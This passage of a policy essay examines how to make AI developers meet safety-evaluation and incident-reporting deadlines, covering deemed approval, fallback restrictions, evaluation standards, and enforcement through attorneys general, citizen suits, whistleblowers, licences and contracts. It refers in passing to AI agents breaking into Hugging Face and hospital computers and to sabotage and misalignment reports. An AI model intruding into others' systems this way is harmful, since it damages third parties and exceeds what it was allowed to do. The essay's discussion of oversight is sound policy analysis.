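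| Deemed refusal | The model stays off the market | Rivals, and officials who would rather not decide | A harmless model waits indefinitely |
| Release with a public notice | The developer may release it but must disclose that testing is unfinished | The developer | Customers ignore the notice |
| Fallback rule | The developer may release it only under restrictions written in advance | Ideally nobody | The restrictions suit the model badly |

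#### Deemed approval

EU law uses deemed approval, which it calls tacit authorisation, for many ordinary business permits. Under the Services Directive of 2006, an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer in time. The response period starts only once the applicant has submitted every document, and the authority can extend it once, for a limited time, if it gives reasons. Member states can choose another rule where the public interest justifies it.

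Treating an authority's silence as approval works for a permit to open a shop, because the authority can inspect the shop afterwards. It works much less well when the main purpose of the process is the examination itself. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Belgium for granting certain environmental permits this way, since the directives concerned required authorities to examine each application.

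American drug law once had the same flaw. Under a 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The sedative thalidomide stayed off the US market in 1960 and 1961 only because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Evidence then arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA to actively approve each drug before it could be sold.

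Much like the 1938 rule, the American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy a model if the government does not finish its review in time. If the NSA is short of staff, the bill can therefore delay a dangerous model by at most 60 days. A developer would also benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly. Pausing the clock while the agency waits for an answer would remove that benefit.

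Anthropic's own draft bill would also let a company proceed if the government says nothing. The Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a court order protects companies from spiteful officials, which is a reasonable fear after the events of June. But the government would need strong evidence to get one, and an unfinished evaluation is unlikely to provide it.

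#### Deemed refusal

Under a licence requirement such as the MONITOR Act's, by contrast, a developer without approval cannot release a model unless the bill makes an exception for late decisions. This is safer for the public in the short run, but it gives officials no reason to hurry and lets a hostile administration easily block a company by doing nothing. English planning law has a partial remedy. If a local authority does not decide an ordinary application within eight weeks, the applicant can appeal as though the authority had refused it, and somebody else then makes the decision.

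Deemed refusal makes the most sense for open-weight models, because nobody can restrict them once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. If a late evaluation finds that a closed model can help design a pathogen, the developer can restrict it the same day.

#### Notices and fallback rules

A public notice is easy to issue and leaves the choice to customers. It might influence a bank deciding which model to buy, but it doesn't protect people who could be harmed by someone else's use of the model. It is better suited to small updates.

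Hammer provisions are the best-known fallback rules in American law. The 1984 waste law made some kinds of disposal illegal in stages if the regulator was late. If the Environmental Protection Agency had no treatment standard for the first group of wastes by August 1988, companies could still bury them, but only in landfills that met minimum technical requirements and after certifying that they had no practical alternative. From May 1990, companies could not put any listed waste that still had no standard into the ground untreated. This gave companies that might have welcomed delay a reason to want the standards finished.

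An AI law could copy the two stages. If the evaluator had not finished by day 45, the developer could offer the model to a limited number of vetted customers, with close monitoring and the safeguards meant for its highest level of risk. If the evaluation was still unfinished on day 90, an independent panel would have two weeks to decide whether to extend the restrictions, and would have to publish its reasons. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 shows that a company can launch this way, but under a written rule the company would know in advance what it could sell, to whom and until when.

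The restrictions have to give both sides a reason to finish the evaluation. If they barely reduce sales, the developer has no reason to help the evaluator finish. But if they amount to a ban, officials can use a missed deadline to block a model without making a case against it.

### Evaluating on a calendar instead of before a launch

Some of the pressure on evaluators comes from the launch date. If a company has already announced a product but can't release it until a test is finished, every extra day of testing costs the company money. A fixed schedule, such as a full evaluation every six months, would separate testing from launches. The evaluator could plan its staffing, the company would have less reason to rush, and the tests would cover models that employees use internally but the company doesn't intend to sell.

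The last of these is the strongest argument for a schedule, because a duty triggered by a release never applies to a model that stays inside the company. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in included a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

But a schedule on its own leaves new models untested for long periods. If evaluations are annual and releases are spread evenly over the year, a new model waits six months on average for its first evaluation, and up to twelve. Evaluating every six months cuts the average wait to three months. A company could also time its riskiest release for the week after an evaluation. By the time the next evaluation found a problem, customers would have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would be more painful than delaying its release would have been.

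A fixed schedule can also rush evaluators, but the pressure should be milder than before a release, because a bad result would not cancel an imminent launch. No study has yet compared scheduled AI evaluations with pre-release ones, so this is a plausible guess.

A safety check before a launch can change the launch date, despite pressure to release, if the people doing it have the authority. OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. Kolter said there had been no pushback. The dates and reasons remain undisclosed, so it is hard to know whether the delays lasted days or months.

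The two approaches work best together. A thorough evaluation every six months could establish what every model the company runs can do, including internal ones. Before a release, the evaluator would then test only what had changed since. A small update might need three days, while a new generation of model would need the full minimum period. The evaluator should decide which category applies, since a developer in a hurry will tend to classify every model as a small update.

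### What counts as a finished evaluation

The definition of "finished" has to exclude a token test, such as fifty quick biology questions, without demanding certainty. Six conditions would go most of the way:

1. Before testing starts, the evaluator files a dated plan that names the abilities and safeguards it will test and the results that would count as dangerous.
2. The last round of tests uses the version the developer will release, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files.
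3. The evaluator spends a minimum amount of staff time and computing power on each ability, and gets a version of the model without its training to refuse.
4. The evaluator shows that its tests can find the problem, by running them on a model that is known to have it.
5. The report gives one of three answers for each ability: found, not found after the stated effort, or inconclusive.
6. The evaluator signs the report and sends it to a regulator at the same time as the developer.

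The fifty questions would fail the third condition and probably the fourth. If they did not flag an older model that experts knew was dangerous, their failure to flag the new one would not be evidence that it is safe.

The option to answer "inconclusive" matters most for the deadline. It lets the evaluator report honestly on day 45 and still be on time, much as a doctor in an English emergency department could meet the deadline by admitting a patient who needed longer. An inconclusive finding would not give the developer a full release, because the fallback restrictions would apply until the evaluator had a firmer answer. Some evaluators might overuse the option to avoid blame. They should therefore have to state what is missing and how many more days the work would take, and the regulator should compare how often different evaluators report inconclusive findings.

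A minimum number of hours can also turn into a target, with staff running easy tests until the hours are up, so somebody has to judge quality as well. METR has done this for reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic supplied adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

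Reviewing a developer's argument takes less time than building an independent one. METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March 2026, nine days after receiving the version it assessed, though it may have seen earlier drafts. A law could require this kind of review for small updates and independent testing for new generations of model. But the reviewer depends on evidence the company chose to collect, so a review alone should not satisfy the six conditions.

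For some risks, nobody can yet write the plan that the first condition requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a draft federal bill relies on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. It predicts that these methods will take years to build and warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement works. A statute can still set deadlines for access and publication in these areas and require a minimum effort, but it should not set a pass mark until researchers have a test that a dangerous model would fail.

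## Who can enforce a promise made to the public?

A household left without power knows when the electricity company repairs the fault late, and it can claim the compensation it is due. But when an AI company finishes a safety evaluation late, millions of people may face a slightly higher risk for a few weeks, and almost none of them will ever know. They are diffuse beneficiaries, each with too small or uncertain a stake to enforce the promise alone. In the American states with frontier AI laws, the state attorney general is responsible for enforcement. If the attorney general ignores a late incident report, nobody else has a clear right to sue over it.

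### Small stakes and losses nobody can prove

Suppose a company misses the deadline for a safety evaluation, and the delay adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that would cost a state's 10 million residents $10 billion. The expected loss is $5 million, or 50 cents per resident. A lawsuit to make the company finish the work would cost $300,000. That is worthwhile for the residents as a group, but a resident suing alone would spend $300,000 to protect 50 cents. Economists call this a collective action problem, because at least 600,000 residents would have to split the bill to break even, and those who refused to contribute would get the same protection free.

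A class action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same claim, can spread the cost of suing, but it doesn't make a loss easier to prove. Courts normally require proof of loss before they award compensation, and most late evaluations will harm nobody.

Even after a disaster, it is difficult to prove that a missed evaluation deadline caused the harm. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show that a punctual evaluation would have found the weakness, that the company would have fixed it before release, that the fix would have held, and that the criminals would not have used a rival's model instead. If each claim is 80% likely to be true given the ones before it, all four together are only 41% likely, and civil courts usually require more than 50%.

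A fixed sum for lateness avoids this problem, because the claimant only has to prove two dates. A statute must still give someone the right to demand the money, and there are five main candidates.

| Enforcer | What it can demand | Who gets the money | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or attorney general | Penalties and court orders | The government | Officials decide not to act |
| Citizen suit | Penalties and court orders | The government, with legal costs for the winner | The claimant cannot show a personal injury |
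| Whistleblower suit for the state | The state's own claim for money | The state, with a share for the whistleblower | Nobody inside the company comes forward |
| Representative action by a qualified body | Court orders and compensation | The consumers it represents | The body cannot afford to sue |
| Designated public-interest claimant | Whatever its statute allows | Usually a public fund | The government cuts its budget or appoints a weak head |

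### Attorneys general

None of the three state laws gives the public a private right of action (a statutory right to sue) over a late report. Under California's SB 53 as enacted, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

An attorney general can investigate, has a staff of lawyers and can sue without having suffered any harm. But the office can also decide not to sue, and it has many other demands on its time. The possible penalties are also small. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53 doesn't reserve any of that money for victims or AI oversight.

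Attorneys general can also use older consumer laws, which may give them more leverage than the AI statutes do. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a court to declare its marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI was under pressure from several sources that autumn, so Florida's lawsuit may not be the only reason for the pause.

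### Citizen suits

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 deals with inactive officials by letting other people sue polluters. A typical suit over a factory's discharges works like this:

1. The factory measures what it puts in the river and files reports that anyone can read.
2. Someone whose interests the pollution affects compares the reports with the factory's permit and finds a breach.
3. They give 60 days' notice to the factory, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency.
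4. If the government is not already pursuing the breach diligently in court, they can sue.
5. The court can order the factory to comply and impose a penalty for each day of violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, and the court can make the factory pay the claimant's legal costs.

The notice period gives the government the first chance to act, and the claimant does not profit from the penalty. The Act also allows suits against the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to perform a duty over which it has no discretion. An AI law could copy that clause to allow suits against a government evaluator that misses its own deadline.

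The first step would be the hardest to copy, because AI incident reports are confidential. Citizen suits fit SB 53's transparency reports better, because anyone can see when a company releases a model without publishing a report.

Another weakness of citizen suits is that they may not cover violations that have ended. In 1987 the Supreme Court limited citizen suits under the Clean Water Act to violations that are continuing or likely to recur. A similar limit would matter more for AI companies than for factories, which tend to pollute repeatedly, because an AI company could end its breach by filing the overdue report.

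### Why Congress cannot give everyone a federal claim

The US Constitution restricts federal courts to real disputes between parties. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a claimant must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court's decision would remedy the injury.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists used a clause in the Endangered Species Act that allowed "any person" to sue to challenge a rule exempting projects abroad from a duty to consult wildlife officials. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-backed projects threatened endangered animals, and said they meant to go back some day. The Supreme Court found these plans too vague to show an imminent injury. It also held that Congress cannot turn the public's shared interest in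 seeing officials obey the law into a personal right that anyone can enforce in federal court.

The injury can be modest if it is personal. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who lived near a South Carolina river had standing because they had stopped swimming and fishing there for fear of a company's mercury discharges, even though the trial judge had found no proof of damage to the river. It would be much harder for people to name something they stopped doing because an AI evaluation was three weeks late.

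*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made claims for money harder still. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court allowed damages for the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion had sent to businesses, but not for the other 6,332, whose false alerts had stayed in its own records. Congress had provided a fixed payment for this kind of breach, but the Court also required concrete harm. A risk of harm that never materialized could not support damages, although an imminent and substantial risk might support a request for a court order.

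Residents exposed to a slightly higher AI risk are in much the same position as the 6,332. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026, such as Hugging Face, would have a far better claim to standing, but they are not the public at large.

The closest precedent for a late incident report is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file annual reports on its hazardous chemicals. When an environmental group gave notice that it would sue, the company filed all the overdue reports. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because the penalties would have gone to the Treasury and not remedied the group's injury, and there was no continuing breach to stop. An AI company could defeat a federal citizen suit the same way by filing its overdue reports as soon as it received notice.

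Congress has more freedom to let people sue when the duty is to publish information. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information that they said election law required a lobbying organisation to disclose. A federal deadline for publishing evaluation results might therefore support suits by people who had a real use for those results.

### State courts and the Public Citizen suit

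These limits bind only federal courts. States set their own rules on standing, and their legislatures often create private rights of action. Research described in Reason puts the number in state law at up to about 10,000, compared with around 300 in federal law. These rights vary widely by state. New York's general consumer statute lets private claimants sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair ones, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*.

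California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and private claimants can sue if they lost money or property because of one. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, so a group that would fail in federal court may succeed in California state court.

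On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and quotes the companies' executives on the dangers of AI. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want an order stopping each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted as grounds to sue in 2023.

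Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits challenge, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

A judge may accept that the groups have standing and still hesitate to halt an industry under a general business statute. An order to file one overdue report would be much easier to grant. It is less clear whether a nonprofit could ask for such an order. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that SB 53 allows no private right of action for noncompliance. But California courts have let claimants sue under the Unfair Competition Law over breaches of statutes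 the claimants could not enforce directly, unless the legislature ruled that out.

The wording of SB 53 supports both sides. Only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, so a company would argue that legislators wanted nobody else to enforce the Act. A nonprofit would reply that it wants a court order, not a penalty, and that the Act expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The Institute for Law & AI expects California's law on disclosing AI training data to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, probably at the Attorney General's discretion. The training data law is an imperfect guide to SB 53, though, because it has no enforcement clause of its own.

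### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people outside management who know when a company discovered an incident. The US False Claims Act of 1863 pays such people to sue companies that cheat the government. The whistleblower files a complaint that stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. If the government takes over the case, the whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and get 25% to 30% if the case succeeds.

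Whistleblowers can sue under the False Claims Act without having been harmed themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that they have standing because the government was injured and has in effect assigned them part of its claim. In the year to September 2024, settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $2.9 billion, including more than $2.4 billion from cases that whistleblowers had started. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring these suits on the government's behalf, although several appeals courts had decided otherwise.

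Filing a safety report late is not a false claim for government money, so a legislature would need to write a new law. Some states already allow such suits over more than public funds. *The New Qui Tam*, named after the Latin term for these suits, notes that 29 states and the District of Columbia have their own versions of the Act, and that Illinois and California also allow suits in the state's name over fraud against private insurers. California lets employees sue for penalties under its labour code too; the employees get 35% of the money and the state gets 65%.

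The reward would have to be much larger than SB 53's penalty allows. A whistleblower's share of 15% to 30% of a $1 million penalty would be $150,000 to $300,000. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that employees of frontier AI companies often earn mid-to-high six figures, so even a successful whistleblower could receive less than a year's pay.

California protects AI whistleblowers but does not pay them a bounty. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for a quick court order and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action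 without the disclosure.

The protection for reporting dangers that break no law matters because California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of illegal conduct, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. But the protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and any engineer who comes across an incident while working on something else. The general statute would still protect the engineer for reporting illegal conduct.

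The New York State Senate's list of the RAISE Act's sections includes none on whistleblowers. The state's labour law, however, protects employees who report illegal conduct or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Illinois has a general Whistleblower Act with similar coverage. In all three states, a protected employee can alert an official to a late report but cannot collect the penalty if the official does nothing.

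### Qualified bodies in the European Union

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, gives the right to sue to organisations that governments have approved in advance. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, have worked publicly on consumer protection for at least a year, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the outcome. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. It can also seek compensation, which goes to the consumers. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs.

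The right to an order without proof of loss suits missed deadlines because the public's loss is hard to prove. The AI Act is also among the laws these bodies can enforce. But it is doubtful that one of them could sue over a late report on a frontier model. The directive covers breaches that harm or may harm consumers' collective interests, and hospital patients threatened by a stray AI agent may not count as consumers of the company that built it. The AI Act also gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and a company would cite that power to seek dismissal of the case.

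Money is another obstacle. A consumer association receives no money for winning an order, and may have to pay a large company's legal costs if it loses. A public grant for cases about missed safety deadlines would help, provided the government could not withdraw it partway through a case.

### A designated claimant

A legislature could instead choose one claimant to represent the whole public. Many American states have a consumer advocate who represents households when a utility asks to raise its prices. The advocate doesn't have to show that any one household cares enough to object. In Britain, approved consumer groups can file a "super-complaint" about a market that works badly for consumers, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. This deadline is useful when the regulator itself is slow to act.

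For AI incident reports, a state could let its advocate read the confidential log of reports, ask a company when it discovered an incident, and claim the fixed sum if the attorney general has not acted within, say, 60 days. The log would give the advocate the evidence that citizens need to sue but cannot get, and one office could protect secrets more easily than the general public could. A salaried advocate would also have no personal reason to bring weak cases.

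An advocate is still an official, though, and a governor who wants to attract AI companies could appoint someone who never sues. A fixed term and funding from a charge on developers would make this harder. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) already requires a large developer to pay a "required share" before it may operate a frontier model in the state, and New York could build on that charge.

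Under a consumer bill on the New York State Senate's website, an injured consumer could choose a nonprofit group to take part in a case on behalf of the public. The consumer would get 30% of the award, the group 15% and the attorney general's enforcement budget 55%. A company could not use its contracts to take away the right to sue. A similar law for AI would have to drop the requirement of an injured consumer, since a late report may not injure anyone.

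### Paying individuals or paying a fund

Dividing a penalty among everyone the deadline protects would be pointless. A $1 million penalty split among California's roughly 39 million residents comes to less than 3 cents each, and posting the cheques would cost many times the penalty itself. The same sum could pay four investigators for a year at $250,000 each, including overheads.

People and organisations with an identifiable loss should be able to claim for it themselves, even if the company also pays into a public fund. For example, if an AI company delays telling a hospital that an agent has entered the hospital's computers, the hospital may spend extra weeks exposed and then pay for a larger clean-up.

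The remaining penalty money can go to victims or to monitoring. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's civil penalty fund compensates people harmed by financial companies. Under the Clean Air Act, penalties from citizen suits go into a fund for enforcement, and a judge can direct up to $100,000 to a project that benefits the environment or public health.

For AI, monitoring looks like a better use of penalty money than a victims' fund. Penalties for late reports would probably be small and irregular, so a fund built from them might hold only a few million dollars when an accident caused $1 billion in damage. Insurance or the company's own liability would have to cover losses on that scale. A few million dollars would be much more useful for paying staff to check old logs and discovery dates.

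If an office collects money through a monitoring fund, legislators may cut its ordinary budget by the same amount. The New York consumer bill requires the money to "supplement and not supplant" the attorney general's existing funding. An office funded by penalties also has a reason to find breaches, so its basic costs should be covered by a regular charge that stays the same whether or not companies are late.

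### The danger of too many suits

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI, 2025) opposes private rights of action for AI enforcement and repeats the label "vigilante actions" for them. It objects that profit-seeking lawyers would bring the cases instead of public prosecutors and argues that state officials already have the tools to protect people.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even if they had never dealt with the business. A Beverly Hills firm, the Trevor Law Group, used this right to sue hundreds of car repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Many owners paid because a lawyer would have cost more. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property.

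A frontier developer is much less vulnerable to this kind of abuse than a repair shop. It can afford to fight a weak case, and there are too few such companies for a law firm to send out hundreds of identical demands. The abuse also depended on who kept the money. A claimant who must give the penalty to a public fund and can recover only reasonable legal costs has little to gain from a trivial case, although lawyers can still inflate their bills.

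Florida's suit strengthens PPI's point about existing tools by showing that a determined attorney general can put real pressure on an AI company. But people need a second enforcer when the attorney general lacks that determination. The Clean Water Act's notice period gives officials the chance to act before a second enforcer does.

Private claimants could also sue over breaches that a sensible official would overlook, such as a report that arrived an hour late because a server failed. A short grace period and a narrow list of accepted excuses would prevent most of these suits. The government could also keep the power to dismiss a case, provided it published its reasons for doing so, much as it can ask a court to end a whistleblower's suit under the False Claims Act.

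The most serious worry is that companies would write down less. If an engineer's message can establish the date of discovery and any outsider can sue over it, lawyers will tell engineers to be careful what they write. Public enforcement creates some of this pressure too, but more potential claimants would increase it. This is a good reason to let one designated claimant sue, rather than everyone, and only over whether a report was late. That claimant could read the report to check the dates, but could not use a frank account of what went wrong as evidence for a larger claim.

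## How can a private AI company be legally bound to a deadline?

Even someone with the right to sue an AI company must show that the company breached a legal duty. That duty can come from a statute, a licence condition, a contract or the company's own public statements. Money deposited in advance can back up any of these. Only a statute or a licence condition can bind a company that is unwilling to make a commitment.

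| Route | Who can impose it | Who can enforce it | Can the company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | A legislature | Whoever the statute names, usually an attorney general or regulator | Only by giving up the regulated activity |
| Licence or market access | A legislature, or a regulator it has authorised | The licensing body | Only by leaving the market |
| Contract | A customer, if the company agrees | The customer, and sometimes a third party | Not alone, until the contract ends |
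| Liability for public statements | Nobody, since the company chooses what to say | Consumer protection officials and investors | Yes, by changing what it says from then on |
| Money deposited in advance | A legislature, regulator or customer, or the company itself | Whoever can demand the money from its holder | Not if the deposit is irrevocable |

### Statutory duties and liability for harm

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that reports an incident late. The company chooses the deadlines in its framework, but the Attorney General can enforce them.

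The company can also change the deadlines in its safety framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A promise in a separate document may fall outside the rule. For example, OpenAI's limits of six and twelve business days for disclosing misalignment are in a separate policy, so a court would first have to decide whether they are part of its safety framework. A deadline in the statute itself, such as New York's 72 hours, has neither problem.

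A company bound by a statute can't withdraw from it but can lobby to replace it. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override certain state laws, including California's, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would also require outside evaluators to report any imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

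On 19 November 2026, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a stricter federal proposal. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would authorize civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections.

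Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would encourage developers to warn victims quickly even without a deadline. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the clean-up costs $2 million if the developer warns the hospital at once but $5 million if it waits a month. A developer liable for the damage would pay an extra $3 million if it waited.

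But if the hospital would never discover the break-in itself, a developer that keeps quiet saves the whole $2 million. A company also pays nothing under liability for harm if it finishes a safety evaluation late and no accident follows. The proposal would work best alongside a separate penalty for lateness that applies whether or not anyone was hurt.

Developers could try to pass this liability to their customers by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that aims to prevent this by banning liability waivers and forced arbitration, and canceling any contract that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would also make liability waivers unenforceable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

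The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments when they published its outline, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that new AI laws will be hard to pass even after Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, partly because President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

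### Licences and access to the market

A regulator can enforce a deadline through a licence that the company needs every day. If the company could not release new models while an incident report was overdue, it would lose sales each day it delayed, and nobody would have to calculate a fine.

The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, which lasted nearly three weeks, showed how powerful such restrictions can be and how badly they can work without rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the restrictions. LawAI criticises the government for relying on legal powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. Officials had used their discretion, case by case, to decide when to shut a company out and when to let it back in.

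A licensing law would set those conditions beforehand. The strictest example in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models and could lose it for violations.

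Revoking a company's licence is too harsh a penalty for a report that is two days late, and a regulator with no milder option may do nothing. A ban on new releases until the report arrives would be more credible, because it is temporary and the company can end it. The statute would have to make the ban automatic, because American administrative law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply before suspending its licence, except in cases of wilful breach or a threat to public safety.

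The licensing body could be a private organization rather than a government department. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Membership in an AI equivalent would also have to be compulsory, or a company could avoid its deadlines by resigning.

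### Contracts with customers

Cloud computing contracts already give customers a credit towards their bill if the service is unavailable for too long in a month. A bank that pays $100,000 a month for access to an AI model could ask for similar terms on safety, such as a 10% credit ($10,000) whenever the supplier takes more than 72 hours to report an incident affecting the bank.

These service-level credits have drawbacks. The customer often has to claim them, the contract may rule out any other remedy, and a credit is worthless to a customer that wants to leave. Small customers also have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Even so, law firms have begun telling clients to ask AI vendors about safety. Baker Botts recommends discussing safety testing and incident reporting, and Tam, in *United States*, suggests reviewing contracts with AI developers for new obligations of this kind.

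Governments have more bargaining power than most buyers. Federal procurement rules have long let agencies set a daily amount that a contractor owes for late delivery when the harm would be hard to estimate. An agency could do the same for late safety evaluations, but this would bind only companies that want government work. For example, new Pentagon contracts could not have bound Anthropic to deadlines after February 2026, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon.

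OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation includes a procurement gate, which would make safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that evaluation methods are missing, so an agency would do best to start with duties that need no new science, such as a deadline for incident reports.

Members of the public usually can't enforce a contract between a company and the government. After a warehouse burned in Rensselaer, New York, its owner sued a water company that had agreed with the city to supply the city's fire hydrants. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 1928 because the contract did not make the company answerable to each resident. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a similar rule, except where the contract provides for such liability. The US Supreme Court also held in 2011 that public clinics could not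 sue drug companies under pricing agreements with the government, because the agreements only repeated duties in a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue.

A contract can avoid some of this by identifying the people it protects (third-party beneficiaries). English law has allowed this since 1999, and the contract can identify them by description. A health service could require its AI supplier to warn "any organisation whose computers the supplier's agents enter without permission", and let each organisation claim a fixed sum if it isn't warned. The health service and the supplier could still agree to remove the clause, but generally not after an organisation had accepted it or relied on it.

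### When a fixed payment becomes a penalty

Liquidated damages are a sum that a contract fixes in advance for a breach. The customer can collect this sum without proving a loss, but courts refuse to enforce it if they consider it a penalty. The customer can then recover only the loss it can prove.

The American Restatement of Contracts allows the parties to set damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Suppose an AI company owes a hospital $20,000 for each day it is late in reporting a break-in. If the hospital expected an undetected intruder to cost it between $10,000 and $50,000 a day, a court would probably enforce the clause. It would probably strike down a flat $5 million charge that was due whether the report was an hour or a month late.

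This test works better for a hospital than for the general public. Most of the expected loss from a late safety evaluation falls on people outside the contract. A business that spends $50,000 a year on a chatbot could hardly justify a payment of $1 million a day by citing the danger to others.

English law is more permissive of such a clause. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold a large stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million. If he then competed with the group, he would lose the payments still due and could have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The court enforced these terms, holding that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it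 can't be a wish to punish.

In the same judgment, the court ruled on a parking charge. Barry Beavis had overstayed a two-hour limit, and the car park's operator, ParkingEye, charged him £85, according to New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court* (2015). ParkingEye won even though it had lost no money from the overstay. Gowling WLG explains that the charge helped ParkingEye manage the car park well and gave it a legitimate income. A missed safety deadline is often similar, since one late report may do no measurable damage, but habitual lateness would defeat the purpose of reporting.

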